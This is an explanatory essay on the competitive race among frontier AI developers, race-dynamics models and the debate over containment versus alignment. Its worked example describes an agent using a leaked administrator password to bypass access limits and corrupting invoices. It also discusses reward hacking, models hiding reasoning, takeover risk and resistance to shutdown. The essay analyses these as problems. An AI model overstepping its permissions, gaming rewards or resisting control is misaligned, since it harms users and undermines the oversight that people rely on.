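# The race to build frontier AI, and whether containment should come before alignment research

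## What the race is, and what containment, licensing and alignment mean

A small number of companies train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, and each tries to release its next model before the others do. These companies are called frontier developers, and the frontier is the highest capability that any model has reached at the time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known, and they compete with Meta, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. Many people inside and outside these companies think the competition makes developers take safety less seriously than they otherwise would, but they disagree about what to do. Some would first limit what AI systems can reach, some would first work out how to give the systems the right aims, and some would have governments license the strongest models. Another group thinks slowing down is the greater danger.

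### What the companies compete for

Money is the most visible part of the race. OpenAI set off the boom with its chatbot ChatGPT in 2022, and in 2025 it took in $13 billion, nearly three times as much as Anthropic. By November 2026, forecasts for the year put Anthropic ahead, with $53 billion to OpenAI's $35 billion, according to Mint's *Anthropic's giant IPO puts the heat on OpenAI*, though the two companies count sales through cloud partners differently. Coding agents, programs that write and repair software, had become the biggest source of business, and Anthropic's sold better. Anthropic has also committed to spending about $895 billion on computing capacity and infrastructure, as News' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026) reported. Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete with Anthropic but are also its investors, customers and distributors, according to Mint's *Anthropic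 shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut*.

Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, listed other prizes: artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that matches people at all mental tasks), AI that improves itself, talent, the best models, or just the top score on some test. He added that the companies dislike calling it a race in public. For example, Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind (now Google's AI laboratory) and runs Microsoft AI, rejected "narratives about a race to AGI" in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025). He also described "immense competitive pressure" there and the danger that less safe systems might develop faster.

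Racing means putting speed before safety because a rival may otherwise arrive first, and a company can compete hard without doing that. The 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks that rivalry can also raise standards. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he called this a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety, and warned of a commercial race to the bottom. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, explained that a race to the top means showing that responsible practice is possible, so that market forces push the rest of the industry to copy it. It does not mean building safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI. Anthropic also takes part in the ordinary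 race, which spurs others to race, and Mowshowitz thinks that the standards it holds up as the "top" are still far too low to make that worthwhile.

### When an error becomes an act

In 2023 the products were mostly chatbots, which answer a question with text. Suleyman saw no real harm in them at that stage, arguing in Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman* that they could produce alarming sentences but could not do much. An agent pursues a task over many steps with tools such as a browser, a terminal or other software. A chatbot's mistake has no effect in the world until a person reads the text, believes it and acts on it, whereas an agent can act on its own mistake by running a command.

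OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) points out that the persistence that lets a model finish long, difficult jobs also gives it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the deployment of AI agents increased sharply in 2025, and the agents also became more autonomous. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that by July 2026 a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI had spilled over into the live systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

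### One fault and six measures

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to maintain its billing software. An update fails because the agent's account doesn't have permission to change the customer database. The agent searches the files it can read and finds an administrator's password that an engineer left in a script. It has no instructions about whether to use the password, but it logs in, forces the update through and corrupts a month of invoices.

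*Alignment* means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its developers or users intend. Here, an aligned agent would find the password, leave it alone and ask a person. The fault may well have come from training. If the developer rewarded practice runs only for getting the update through, a run that used a borrowed password earned the full reward. Engineers call this reward hacking, which means collecting the reward without achieving what the trainers wanted. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's remedies, which include reward systems that detect and discourage unsafe behaviour, and training that makes models more honest about their own actions.

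An agent that asked permission in ten thousand tests might still not ask in a situation the tests didn't cover. *Alignment theory* is the part of the field that looks for a general account of why a system would keep its intended aims, including in untested situations and at levels of ability that no present model has. For the billing agent, such an account would have to explain why a much stronger successor would keep asking permission. No such account is generally accepted. According to Reed's summary of a June 2026 interview with the 80,000 Hours Podcast, Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, thinks the companies' plans might work but sees no compelling evidence that they will keep working beyond human-level ability.

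*Containment* limits what the agent can reach and do without changing its aims. The company would run the agent in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, with a copy of the billing software and no connection to the live database. The agent might still try the password, but it would not open anything. But a contained agent also cannot repair the live system by itself, so an engineer has to check its work and apply it there, which takes time the company bought the agent partly to save.

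*Security measures* protect computers, networks and model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) against theft, intrusion and misuse, whoever is responsible. At the billing company, they would have kept the password out of the script or made it expire long ago, which would have stopped a burglar or a resentful employee as well as the agent. Security overlaps with containment. OpenAI classes sandboxes, which it describes as limiting what AI systems can access or affect, as security, and treats monitoring as a separate safeguard. Its monitoring system is meant to issue an alert within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces, and staff are expected to pause the work if they cannot rule out a false alarm within another 30 minutes. That might be soon enough to save the billing company's backups, but too late to save its invoices.

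*Licensing* applies much earlier, and it binds the developer. A licensing law forbids training or releasing certain models without official permission. A regulator might keep the agent off the market until the developer has evidence that it respects limits on its access. Suleyman used aviation as his example in 2023, telling Axios that it owes its safety to "an extremely strict licensing regime". A licence does not make a model safer by itself, but it forces the developer to use the other measures. How well it works depends on the tests that the regulator knows how to set.

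*Pacing* means deliberately slowing gains in capability so that safety work can keep up, without halting development. The developer might keep selling the billing agent but delay a stronger one until its staff understood why this one took the password. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* explains that Amodei would combine pacing with embedded evaluators, outside assessors who have continuing, employee-like access and check whether a company does what it claims. Musk endorsed the call, but in a narrower sense. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he thought that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead keep new capabilities from the public. That would protect the billing company, but it would do less to protect the developer, whose staff would still be working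 with the stronger agent.

Developers rarely rely on a single measure. OpenAI, for example, reports that it paused access to a long-running model in limited internal use after finding that the model was failing in ways earlier tests had missed. It then built new tests, improved the model's alignment, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions and gave users more control before restoring limited access.

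### Two meanings of containment

Containment also has a far wider meaning, and Suleyman has used both. In *The Coming Wave* (2023), Suleyman and Bhaskar defined it as "the ability to monitor, curtail, control, and potentially even close down technologies". They wanted society to contain AI and synthetic biology as a whole. In *AI can be an extraordinary force for good*, an extract from the book, Suleyman (2023) described interlocking technical, social and legal mechanisms and warned readers against picturing a "magic box" that seals a technology away. He called regulation essential but insufficient, since it stops neither accidents nor determined wrongdoers and leaves nations with every strategic reason to press on.

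He proposed questions for judging how hard a technology is to contain in this sense, such as whether it has many uses, whether its price is falling, and whether it can operate without oversight. By these measures the billing agent would be hard to contain, because it is software, the same model could do many other jobs, and it works at night with nobody watching. In the technical sense, containing the agent means keeping it out of that database, while in the wide sense it means being able to find and switch off every copy, even if ten thousand companies had installed the agent before anyone discovered its fault.

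Whether containment can be ranked ahead of alignment research depends on how broadly the word is used. Suleyman's book sets out ten steps towards containment. According to a review in Issues in Science and Technology, the first are more money for safety engineering, audits of safety measures, and slowing development, perhaps through export controls. Containment in this sense includes research, so it makes no sense to rank one ahead of the other. By November 2025 Suleyman was using the word more narrowly. His essay on superintelligence defined "contain" as "secure and control" and distinguished it from "align", which he took to mean making a system care enough about people not to harm them. LatestLY's *Microsoft AI CEO Mustafa Suleyman Warns Industry Against Rushing AI Development* reported that in January 2026 he urged the industry to put containment before alignment. He was then ranking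 two separate kinds of work.

### Several aims under the name of alignment

"Alignment" also has several meanings. *Position* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) distinguishes three ideals that researchers pursue under the name. Under task reliability, a system is aligned if it does what its developers want it to do. Under social judiciousness, a system is considered together with the people and institutions around it, and is misaligned if it creates or worsens undesirable trends in society. Takeover avoidance concerns future systems smarter than people, which might pursue harmful goals and hide them until nobody could interfere.

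The billing agent falls short of each ideal in a different way. It did poorly on task reliability, because a competent administrator would have installed the update and kept the invoices. Someone concerned with social judiciousness might ask who answers to the customers with wrong bills, now that the company has let its engineers go. Someone concerned with takeover avoidance would care little about the invoices and worry that the agent got around a limit on its access because the limit blocked its goal.

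The remedies can also conflict. Making fewer false statements and understanding its surroundings better would make the agent more reliable, but also better at finding passwords and telling a test from real work. In an example from Jha and colleagues, people worried about misinformation want fewer hallucinations (a model's confident falsehoods), while people worried about takeover may object to the gain in competence unless it comes with specific countermeasures. Training against reasoning that looks bad carries a similar risk, because the agent may stop mentioning the password but keep using it.

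This argument rests on concepts and examples. Jha and colleagues did not measure how often such conflicts arise, and they leave to future experiments whether reducing hallucinations increases the capacity for scheming. They also grant that some work, such as filtering training data, may serve both social judiciousness and takeover avoidance with little loss of reliability. The distinction still matters for any call to fund alignment first. Customers pay for reliability, so companies will fund much of that work anyway. Work on preventing takeover has no such market, and a budget for "alignment" could grow for years with little of the money going to preventing takeover.

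### What it means to put something first

The dispute involves two questions. Does competition make developers discount safety? If it does, what should come first in effort, money and law: containment and security, alignment research, licensing, or keeping up the pace? People who answer the second question often misunderstand each other, because "first" can mean first in time, first in the budget, or a condition that a developer must meet before it deploys a model.

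OpenAI's post of August 2026 contains examples of all three kinds of priority. The company was giving safety and alignment work priority in time by moving it into newly secured computing environments before other work. It gave monitoring priority in the budget, estimating that this added roughly 20% to the computing power used by the monitored work. It also made alignment a condition for training, rather than for release, by keeping its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) on hold until smaller runs had produced more evidence of alignment.

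Suleyman's 2025 formula, to avoid harm "and then" accelerate, was about order in time. Amodei has moved from describing safety as a share of the budget towards making it a condition. In his September essay he wrote that Anthropic had always devoted a substantial fraction of its efforts to risk, but that this was no longer enough without slower gains in capability. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, he promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

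Some of the disagreement disappears once people say which sense of "before" they mean. The billing company can lock its database tonight, its supplier can spend most of next year's safety money on better training, and both can keep the agent away from live accounts until it passes a test. Containment then comes first in time and alignment first in the budget, without contradiction. The remaining disagreement is over scarce engineers and computing power, and over conditions that nobody yet knows how to meet. If Irving is right about the evidence, a rule requiring proof of alignment before the release of any system beyond human level would, for now, ban such releases. A condition can burden a developer more than a budget commitment because it can block the product entirely, and developers are most tempted to relax it when a rival has just launched.

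## Why a developer gains by deploying first

A developer that launches after its rivals can lose customers, usage data, money for computing power, and help with building its next model. The prospectus that Anthropic filed in October 2026, before selling shares to the public, has figures on several of these advantages. These advantages explain why a company is tempted to hurry, but not why it would hurry against advice it believes. Economists and philosophers have built models of the race to explain this, and the models differ on how much of the haste comes from the reward for winning and how much from everyone sharing the danger.

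### What early deployment brings in

More than half of the Fortune 500 each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*. Once such a company has connected an agent to its billing system, written instructions for it and taught staff to check its work, switching suppliers means redoing much of this. A rival therefore has to offer something clearly better or much cheaper.

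Still, customers do switch developers. Anthropic started well behind OpenAI and overtook it, though only "for now", as Parekh (2026) put it in *AI*. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue grew 45% over the previous quarter, to $16.8 billion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, considered that weak by the company's standards and attributed it partly to a period of problems with the quality of its models, at a time when OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressing people. Developers can also lose customers to open-weight models, which anyone can download and which can be cheaper to run, as Mills (2026) reported in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*. Deploying first therefore gives a developer a head start with customers, but the race is no less intense, because those customers can leave and the developer has to keep launching good models to hold on to them.

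The value of usage data is harder to measure. When an agent works inside a real company, its developer can learn which of the agent's commands people reverse and which jobs it abandons halfway. Tests written in advance miss some of this. For example, OpenAI learned about the failures of its long-running model only after staff started using it. A rival without users has to guess at such cases. But customers may not want a supplier to keep their records, and Mowshowitz lists data retention among the troubles of Anthropic's Fable model in that weak quarter.

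Revenue pays for computing power, so a developer with large computing bills can't easily hold back a finished model. Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036, and up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, on terms that run into 2029, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. The SpaceXAI bill comes to about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is running, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. Three months at that rate is more than half of what Anthropic earned in the third quarter.

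Anthropic could survive a few months of delay. By Mowshowitz's count, it had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion of it. Revenue matters at least as much for its effect on investors. After Anthropic disclosed some of its finances, some investors cut their valuation of the company from roughly $2 trillion to about $1.5 trillion within a week, though AI shares were falling generally at the time. Mills describes pressure on both Anthropic and OpenAI to keep offering better models to justify such valuations. Funders will also expect a return on what companies spend scaling AI, which a Goldman Sachs estimate cited by Mills puts at more than $7 trillion over the next five years.

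The last gain could outgrow the others. If one model shortens the development of the next by a month, and that model shortens the development of its successor by two, a small lead grows into a large one. In Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic's business plan centers on "closing the loop", meaning AI that improves itself, and the company will lose to its rivals without it. Anthropic's model Claude already "leads" 26% of the company's AI development tasks, a figure repeated in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

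A developer can use a new model for its own research without releasing it, so Musk's proposal to keep new capabilities from the public would not affect this part of the race. The risk to safety is also clearest here. Anthropic warned investors that AI-assisted research may advance its models faster than it can develop and validate safety measures, and CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* highlighted the company's admission that there may be too little time to evaluate new models at all. Inc. Russia reported that, according to an amended filing, Anthropic had already used AI to develop models whose jumps in capability its staff recognised only when the models were complete.

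### Why a developer discounts advice it believes

Suppose a safety adviser at the company that makes the billing agent asks for one more month of testing. The chief executive may refuse even if she thinks the adviser is right, because launching now lets her company keep the contracts, while much of the harm from a bad launch would fall on customers with wrong invoices and, in the worst case, on people who never bought anything. A developer has this incentive to launch early even when a disaster would ruin it too. If a disaster would destroy three developers of equal size, each counts only its own third of the industry's loss and none of the harm to the rest of the world.

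The adviser's month also costs money straight away, while its benefit may never be visible, because nobody sees a disaster that the extra tests prevented. If the tests find nothing, the month looks wasted. Delay might not even make the world safer. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) notes that waiting gives safety researchers time to learn but also leaves the world exposed to existing models for longer. Gan calculates that slowing down would increase the danger if safety researchers learned nothing in the meantime.

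The chief executive can't see whether her rivals are being careful, because their launches are public but their repeated tests and abandoned training runs are not. Outside checks are of limited help. Mills reports that models now disclose less about how they reach their answers, that thousands of semi-autonomous agents are very hard to audit in real time, and that some evaluators have close ties to the industry they judge. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that competitors in such conditions undervalue waiting because they see coming second as a threat to their existence.

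A developer that considers itself the careful one has a further reason to hurry. Mowshowitz relays a complaint from a critic, Nathan Calvin, about an Anthropic comment that "you can't do safety from second place". A developer that believes this will see speed as a safety measure. But several developers can each consider themselves the careful one, and then they all speed up for the sake of safety.

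### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) turns this kind of reasoning into a small mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and each chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is *c* − *s*, so precautions lower it, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The outcome depends only on the winner's safety level, because the winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

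A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it dislikes a rival's success as much as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own. They imagine teams reaching it in small steps, each cutting its precautions a little because the other just did.

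Take two teams that know each other's capability, and call the leader's advantage *Δ*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake it by choosing slightly less than *s* − *Δ*. The follower would then win with that level of safety, so winning is worth about *s* − *Δ* to it. Holding back is worth *s*(1 − *e*), the chance that the leader's AI works times what a rival's success is worth. The follower therefore holds back as long as

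*s* − *Δ* ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which is the same as *s* ≤ *Δ*/*e*.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing the race, so it chooses a safety level of *Δ*/*e* or 1, whichever is smaller. This matches the paper's formula.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. To win, the follower would have to cut its own safety below 0.2, and winning that way would be worth less than 0.2 to it. Holding back is worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so it holds back. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6 instead, the follower could win with a level just under 0.4. That is worth more than the 0.3 it would get by holding back, so it would overtake. With the same lead and enmity of 1, the leader's safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. As the lead shrinks to zero, the leader's safety does too, even if enmity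 is mild.

The *e* in this calculation is the follower's, so making the leader better-natured would change nothing in this case. The leader would already like to take more precautions, but the team behind would then overtake it. A bigger lead would help, and so would a follower that minded losing less.

The paper also varies what the teams know. Its formulas give the following chances of disaster when both enmity and the maximum capability *μ* are 0.5.

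| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 50% | 80% |
| Only its own capability | 78% | 86% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% |

Risk is lowest when teams know nothing about any team's capability, including their own, a result that surprised Armstrong and colleagues. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risk, and two teams that know they are close have a reason to skimp on safety to get ahead of each other, but a team that knows nothing can only treat itself as average. The order of the other two rows can change. When skill counts for much more (*μ* = 2) and enmity is 1, two teams face no risk if they know nothing, a 33% risk if each knows only its own capability, and a 42% risk if everything is public.

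More teams usually mean more danger, because close rivals become more likely. But more teams can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. In that case only weak teams skimp on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. Frontier developers publish test scores with each launch, so they are probably closest to the case where everyone's capability is known. Publishing less would be an odd remedy, though, and Armstrong and colleagues concede that secrecy can undermine the trust that agreements need.

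### When firms race towards a prize not worth having

In that model, a team's expected payoff is never below zero. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents a model in which it can be. Firms divide scarce resources between speed, which raises the chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance of doom. If the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. Beyond a critical number of firms, each keeps racing even though it expects achieving AGI to do it more harm than good.

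Dziuda argues in UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. Suppose, with invented numbers, that safe AGI is worth 40 to the firm that builds it and a disaster costs every firm 100. If two equal firms race, the chance of disaster is 30%. Each firm then has a 35% chance of building safe AGI, for an expected gain of 14, and an expected loss of 30 from disaster, which leaves it at −16. If one firm quits, the other continues less hastily, and the chance of disaster falls to 20%. The firm that quit is then at −20, so it would rather have stayed in, although both would be better off at zero if neither built anything.

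This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither raced. A firm racing alone would expect 12 here, so it would keep racing even if its rival stopped. If the risk were 30% even with only one firm racing, racing alone would be worth −2, and a firm that trusted its rival to stop would stop too. A forum post titled *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* disputes the usual description of the race and gives readers sliders for their own estimates of the chance of doom. These estimates matter because a developer that thinks the danger is small has to be bound or paid to slow down, while one that thinks it is large may only need to be sure that the others will slow down too.

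The model explains why a chief executive might warn about AI and still build it as fast as possible. In the model, such executives also have a selfish reason to ask for regulation, since a rule that binds every firm relieves the pressure on each to cut corners. A firm can sometimes benefit from committing to more safety and less speed, because rivals should also slow down if they believe the commitment. But they may doubt it, since firms can see little of each other's precautions.

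Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each firm more computing power always brings AGI sooner. But where there are few competitors, it may also make AGI safer, because firms then have enough for safety work as well as their other work. The researchers therefore don't recommend simply restricting developers' access to chips. Dziuda would limit the number of competitors and support those that remain, and all three see merit in a government-sponsored project that puts safety before speed. The number of competitors depends on who is counted. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns, but only a few of today's developers are near the frontier.

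### How much of the haste comes from the prize

Gan tries to quantify the motives by imagining three developers in the period between the first AI that automates machine-learning engineering and the first that surpasses human scientists in every field. When they race, each puts half of its computing power into making models more capable and 5% into safety, and the period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. The length, the risk and the number of developers come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan calls his baseline illustrative.

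He then asks how much a month of delay must reduce the risk of catastrophe before a developer will accept it. He measures the reduction in cumulative hazard, which is the sum of the monthly rates of catastrophe over the whole period. Three motives determine how large the reduction must be.

Discounting, the ordinary preference for money now over money later, accounts for 0.25% a month. If one rule slowed all developers equally, discounting would be the only factor, because no developer would lose its place to a competitor.

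That figure triples, adding 0.5%, because the three developers share the hazard. Each counts only a third of the danger its own speed creates, so delay has to do three times as much good before it seems worthwhile.

The contest adds 7.5%. In Gan's model, a developer a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance of winning the commercial prize, compared with one third if all three are level. A month of delay loses part of that advantage.

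A racing developer therefore wants each month of waiting to reduce the risk of catastrophe by about 8.3%, 33 times the reduction a common rule would require. Under the best common rule, the period lasts 69 months and the risk falls to 6%. That rule leaves only 0.06% of computing power for capability research, which is closer to a halt than to what most people mean by pacing. If the rule can delay AI by at most a year, the best version lowers the risk only to 47%.

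The contest appears to dominate that sum, but its share of the extra catastrophe risk depends on the order in which Gan removes the motives from the model. He removes them one at a time, and the two motives multiply each other's effects. A developer that ignores two thirds of the danger it creates in effect triples the weight it gives to everything it gains by moving fast, including the prize.

| Gan's estimates | Racing carries a 75% risk | Racing carries a 25% risk |
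|---|---|---|
| Risk under the best common rule | 6% | 4% |
| Contest's share of the extra risk, if removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Contest's share, if removed after shared hazard | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two orders | 65% | 44% |

A more serious weakness is that Gan didn't measure how strongly developers want the prize. He assumed that they put half of their computing power into research, then set the strength of the contest to explain that share. The 7.5% is what discounting and shared hazard leave unexplained. If the risk at full speed is below about 12%, those two factors explain the whole share, and the contest is not needed as a cause. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5% to 10%. He replies that his figure should be higher because it assumes a full-speed race and the survey estimates don't. That is fair, but the case for blaming the prize then depends on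 thinking the danger is large. If it is small, developers race because a third of a small danger isn't enough to deter them.

In this model, the risk also rises with the number of competitors. Two developers would put 11% of their computing power into capability research and face a 53% risk, while four would put in 95%, the most the model allows, and face 81%. For these figures, Gan assumes that the industry's total hazard at any given pace doesn't depend on the number of developers. If each extra developer adds its own hazard, individual developers may slow down as others join, but the total risk still rises in the cases he calculated.

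Gan applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. The signatories promise internal controls on their models, an internal team to make sure the controls work, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and doesn't mention speed. In Gan's model, it therefore leaves the race as fast as before, because a developer gains as much from hurrying as it did before signing, and turning the four promises into law wouldn't change that.

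The accord might still make developers safer at a given speed, but the model suggests that they would go faster in response, which would offset some of that gain. If every developer had to put 25% of its computing power into safety, up from 5%, racing developers would raise their research share from 50% to 75%, and the risk would fall only to about 54%. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the risk would fall to 4%. Gan doesn't model the audits themselves, so his figures leave out the benefit of an auditor stopping a dangerous launch.

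Slowing down alone doesn't achieve much more. If one of the three developers adopted the pace of the common rule, the others would slow from 50% to 35%, and the risk would fall to 57%. That reduction is about a quarter of what the rule would achieve if it bound everyone. According to Mowshowitz's reading of its prospectus, Anthropic takes a similar view and will bring in embedded evaluators on its own but will not slow down on its own. Gan finds one substitute for a rule. If every developer published its capability findings immediately, nobody could get ahead, and all would slow to the coordinated pace. He admits that real releases come late and incomplete, and that foreign rivals read them too.

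In his model, developers choose one speed at the start and keep to it. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) lets two firms change speed at every date, which affects whether restraint can last.

### One winner, a fixed prize and safety that only slows

These models share some assumptions that the industry doesn't obviously meet.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the race ends when the first team wins. The actual race continued after OpenAI took the lead, and Anthropic later overtook OpenAI. A developer that can come back from second place has less reason to ignore its safety staff. In Gan's model, halving the weight given to early arrival lowers the research share from 50% to 8% and the risk from 75% to 49%. The best counterargument is that self-improving AI might turn a temporary lead into a permanent one. Nobody has shown that it will, but developers act on what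 they expect, and Anthropic has told investors that it expects to lose without self-improving AI.

Companies could also change the prize by agreeing in advance to share it. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* builds on the model of Armstrong and colleagues to study such an agreement, in which the winner promises to give away part of any extreme profits. In the two-team example, this lowers enmity, *e*, because the loser now receives something when its rival succeeds. If sharing lowers *e* from 0.5 to 0.4, the leader's safety rises from 0.4 to 0.5, and the chance of disaster falls from 60% to 50%. However, the winner has to keep its promise, and money may not satisfy a developer that wanted to win because it trusted nobody else with the technology.

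The most doubtful assumption is that safety only slows a developer down. It is a common one. *Information Hazards in AI Races* describes an "inherent safety-performance tradeoff", and many people call the cost of safety work an "alignment tax". The assumption is partly wrong for the billing agent, because an agent that asks before using a stray password is a better product than one that corrupts a month of invoices, and a customer will pay more for it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues more generally that AI companies' safety spending is hard to separate from their spending on quality, and that fierce competition should lead them to spend a good deal on preventing many kinds of accident. Amodei's hope for a race to the top depends on something like this being true.

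In the two-team example, suppose precautions slow a team only half as much as Armstrong and colleagues assume, because they also improve its product enough to make up for the other half. To close a lead of 0.2, the follower now has to give up 0.4 in safety instead of 0.2, so overtaking is less tempting. With enmity of 0.5, the leader can maintain a safety level of 0.8, and the chance of disaster drops from 60% to 20%.

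But customers will mostly pay for precautions against harms they notice. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* finds the opposite pattern for catastrophes, and cites a growing number of stories about leading firms rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities. Those tests delay a launch, and customers can't tell from the product whether the developer finished them.

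## The case for putting containment first

On 7 January 2026, Suleyman wrote on X that the industry's talk about alignment risked "putting the cart before the horse", because "you can't steer something you can't control". NDTV Profit's *You Can’t Steer Something You Can’t Control, Says Microsoft AI CEO* quoted the post and reported that he compared alignment without enforceable limits to "asking nicely". According to The News International's *Microsoft AI chief questions how safe current AI really is*, he wanted containment in place before alignment and objected to companies treating the two as the same technical problem.

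Suleyman never argued that containment makes alignment unnecessary. NDTV Profit reported that he regarded both as red lines, a stance he called novel in the industry. *Microsoft executives draw a red line* (The News International, 2026) reported that he went further on 30 November 2026, telling Axios that "if we can't align it we should not build it". The two statements are consistent if the January one was about the order of work and the November one was about what a company needs before it builds something much stronger. A developer could contain the models it has now and still refuse to build a superintelligence (a system far beyond human ability) until it knew how to align one. Suleyman's position therefore doesn't support building a misaligned superintelligence and containing it.

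### An argument from distrust

The argument for containment first starts from the claim that nobody can yet verify what a model is aiming at. Engineers can, however, test limits on a model's access without knowing its aims. Societies already restrict access to many dangerous things instead of trusting everyone's character. Developers should therefore have to show that their limits work before they deploy a system.

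Suleyman wrote in his 2025 essay that he had met no developer, safety researcher or policy expert with a reassuring answer to how to guarantee that a superintelligence is safe. That is only testimony, and he invited readers to rebut it. His dispute with Anthropic in September 2026 over whether its model Claude might be conscious gives a better reason to think that a model's aims are hard to verify. CNA's *Microsoft AI chief calls out Anthropic's approach to AI consciousness* reported his view that Claude's statements about possible feelings are not independent evidence, because its training encourages them. The same applies to a model's statements about its aims. If the developer of the billing agent rewards it for saying that it respects permissions, it will probably say so whether or not it would use a stray password. Watching the agent is better than asking it, but the developer can only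 watch it in situations the developer has thought to set up.

Testing a limit is simpler. To find out whether the agent can reach the live database, an engineer can try the password herself from inside the sandbox. If it doesn't work for her, it won't work for the agent, whether the agent is obedient, confused or hostile. Security specialists often work this way. In a study of how to protect model weights, the research organisation RAND (2024) classified attackers by their resources and capabilities, not by their motives. It put disgruntled employees in the same category as famous criminal groups because defending against either takes a comparable investment. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) also starts from what a model can do. The company tracks capabilities that could threaten national security or public safety on a large scale, and analyses how each might lead to harm.

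However, a limit that stops one agent may not stop a more capable one. The engineer has shown that the password doesn't work, but a stronger agent might find a way in that she never considered. RAND's experts agreed much more about what weak attackers could do than about what the strongest could, and RAND warned that it might be underestimating the threat, partly because many advanced attacks never become public. So a developer can test a limit without knowing the agent's aims, but it needs a good estimate of the agent's abilities. That estimate gets harder to make as models become more capable than the people who test them. A later section covers how well limits held against the agents of 2026.

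Suleyman himself doesn't think control is wholly independent of training. He told Reuters that Claude would be much harder to switch off or control if Anthropic taught it that its welfare might matter. If he is right, a developer can weaken containment through what it teaches the model, even if it leaves the sandbox unchanged. The engineer's test of the password would not reveal this, because it checks only the barrier and not how the agent responds to an order to stop.

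The comparison between AI and other dangers predates the current dispute. When Suleyman called for containment in 2023, Axios noted that the word once described the American policy of limiting Soviet expansion and is now mostly associated with nuclear power. The steel and concrete around a reactor hold in radiation regardless of how careful the operators are, and a bank may require two signatures on a large payment even if its staff are honest.

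But societies check character as well. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) recommends vetting people who work with sensitive AI capabilities, alongside technical limits on what AI agents can do. Institutions combine the two because almost any useful job gives someone access to something they could misuse. The comparison therefore supports limits on access, but it doesn't show that limits should always come before checks on character. A stronger reason to put limits first with AI is that employers have long experience of judging people from references, past conduct and legal records, while developers have been judging models for only a few years.

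If developers had to show before deployment that their limits work, the supplier of the billing agent would have to demonstrate that the agent can't change the live database without an engineer's approval. The supplier would not have to explain why the agent tried to. For an ordinary agent, one demonstration before release might be enough until the supplier updated the model or gave it new tools. For a system that keeps improving itself, Suleyman thinks the work of containing and aligning it would have to continue "in perpetuity", so a test passed at launch would soon be out of date.

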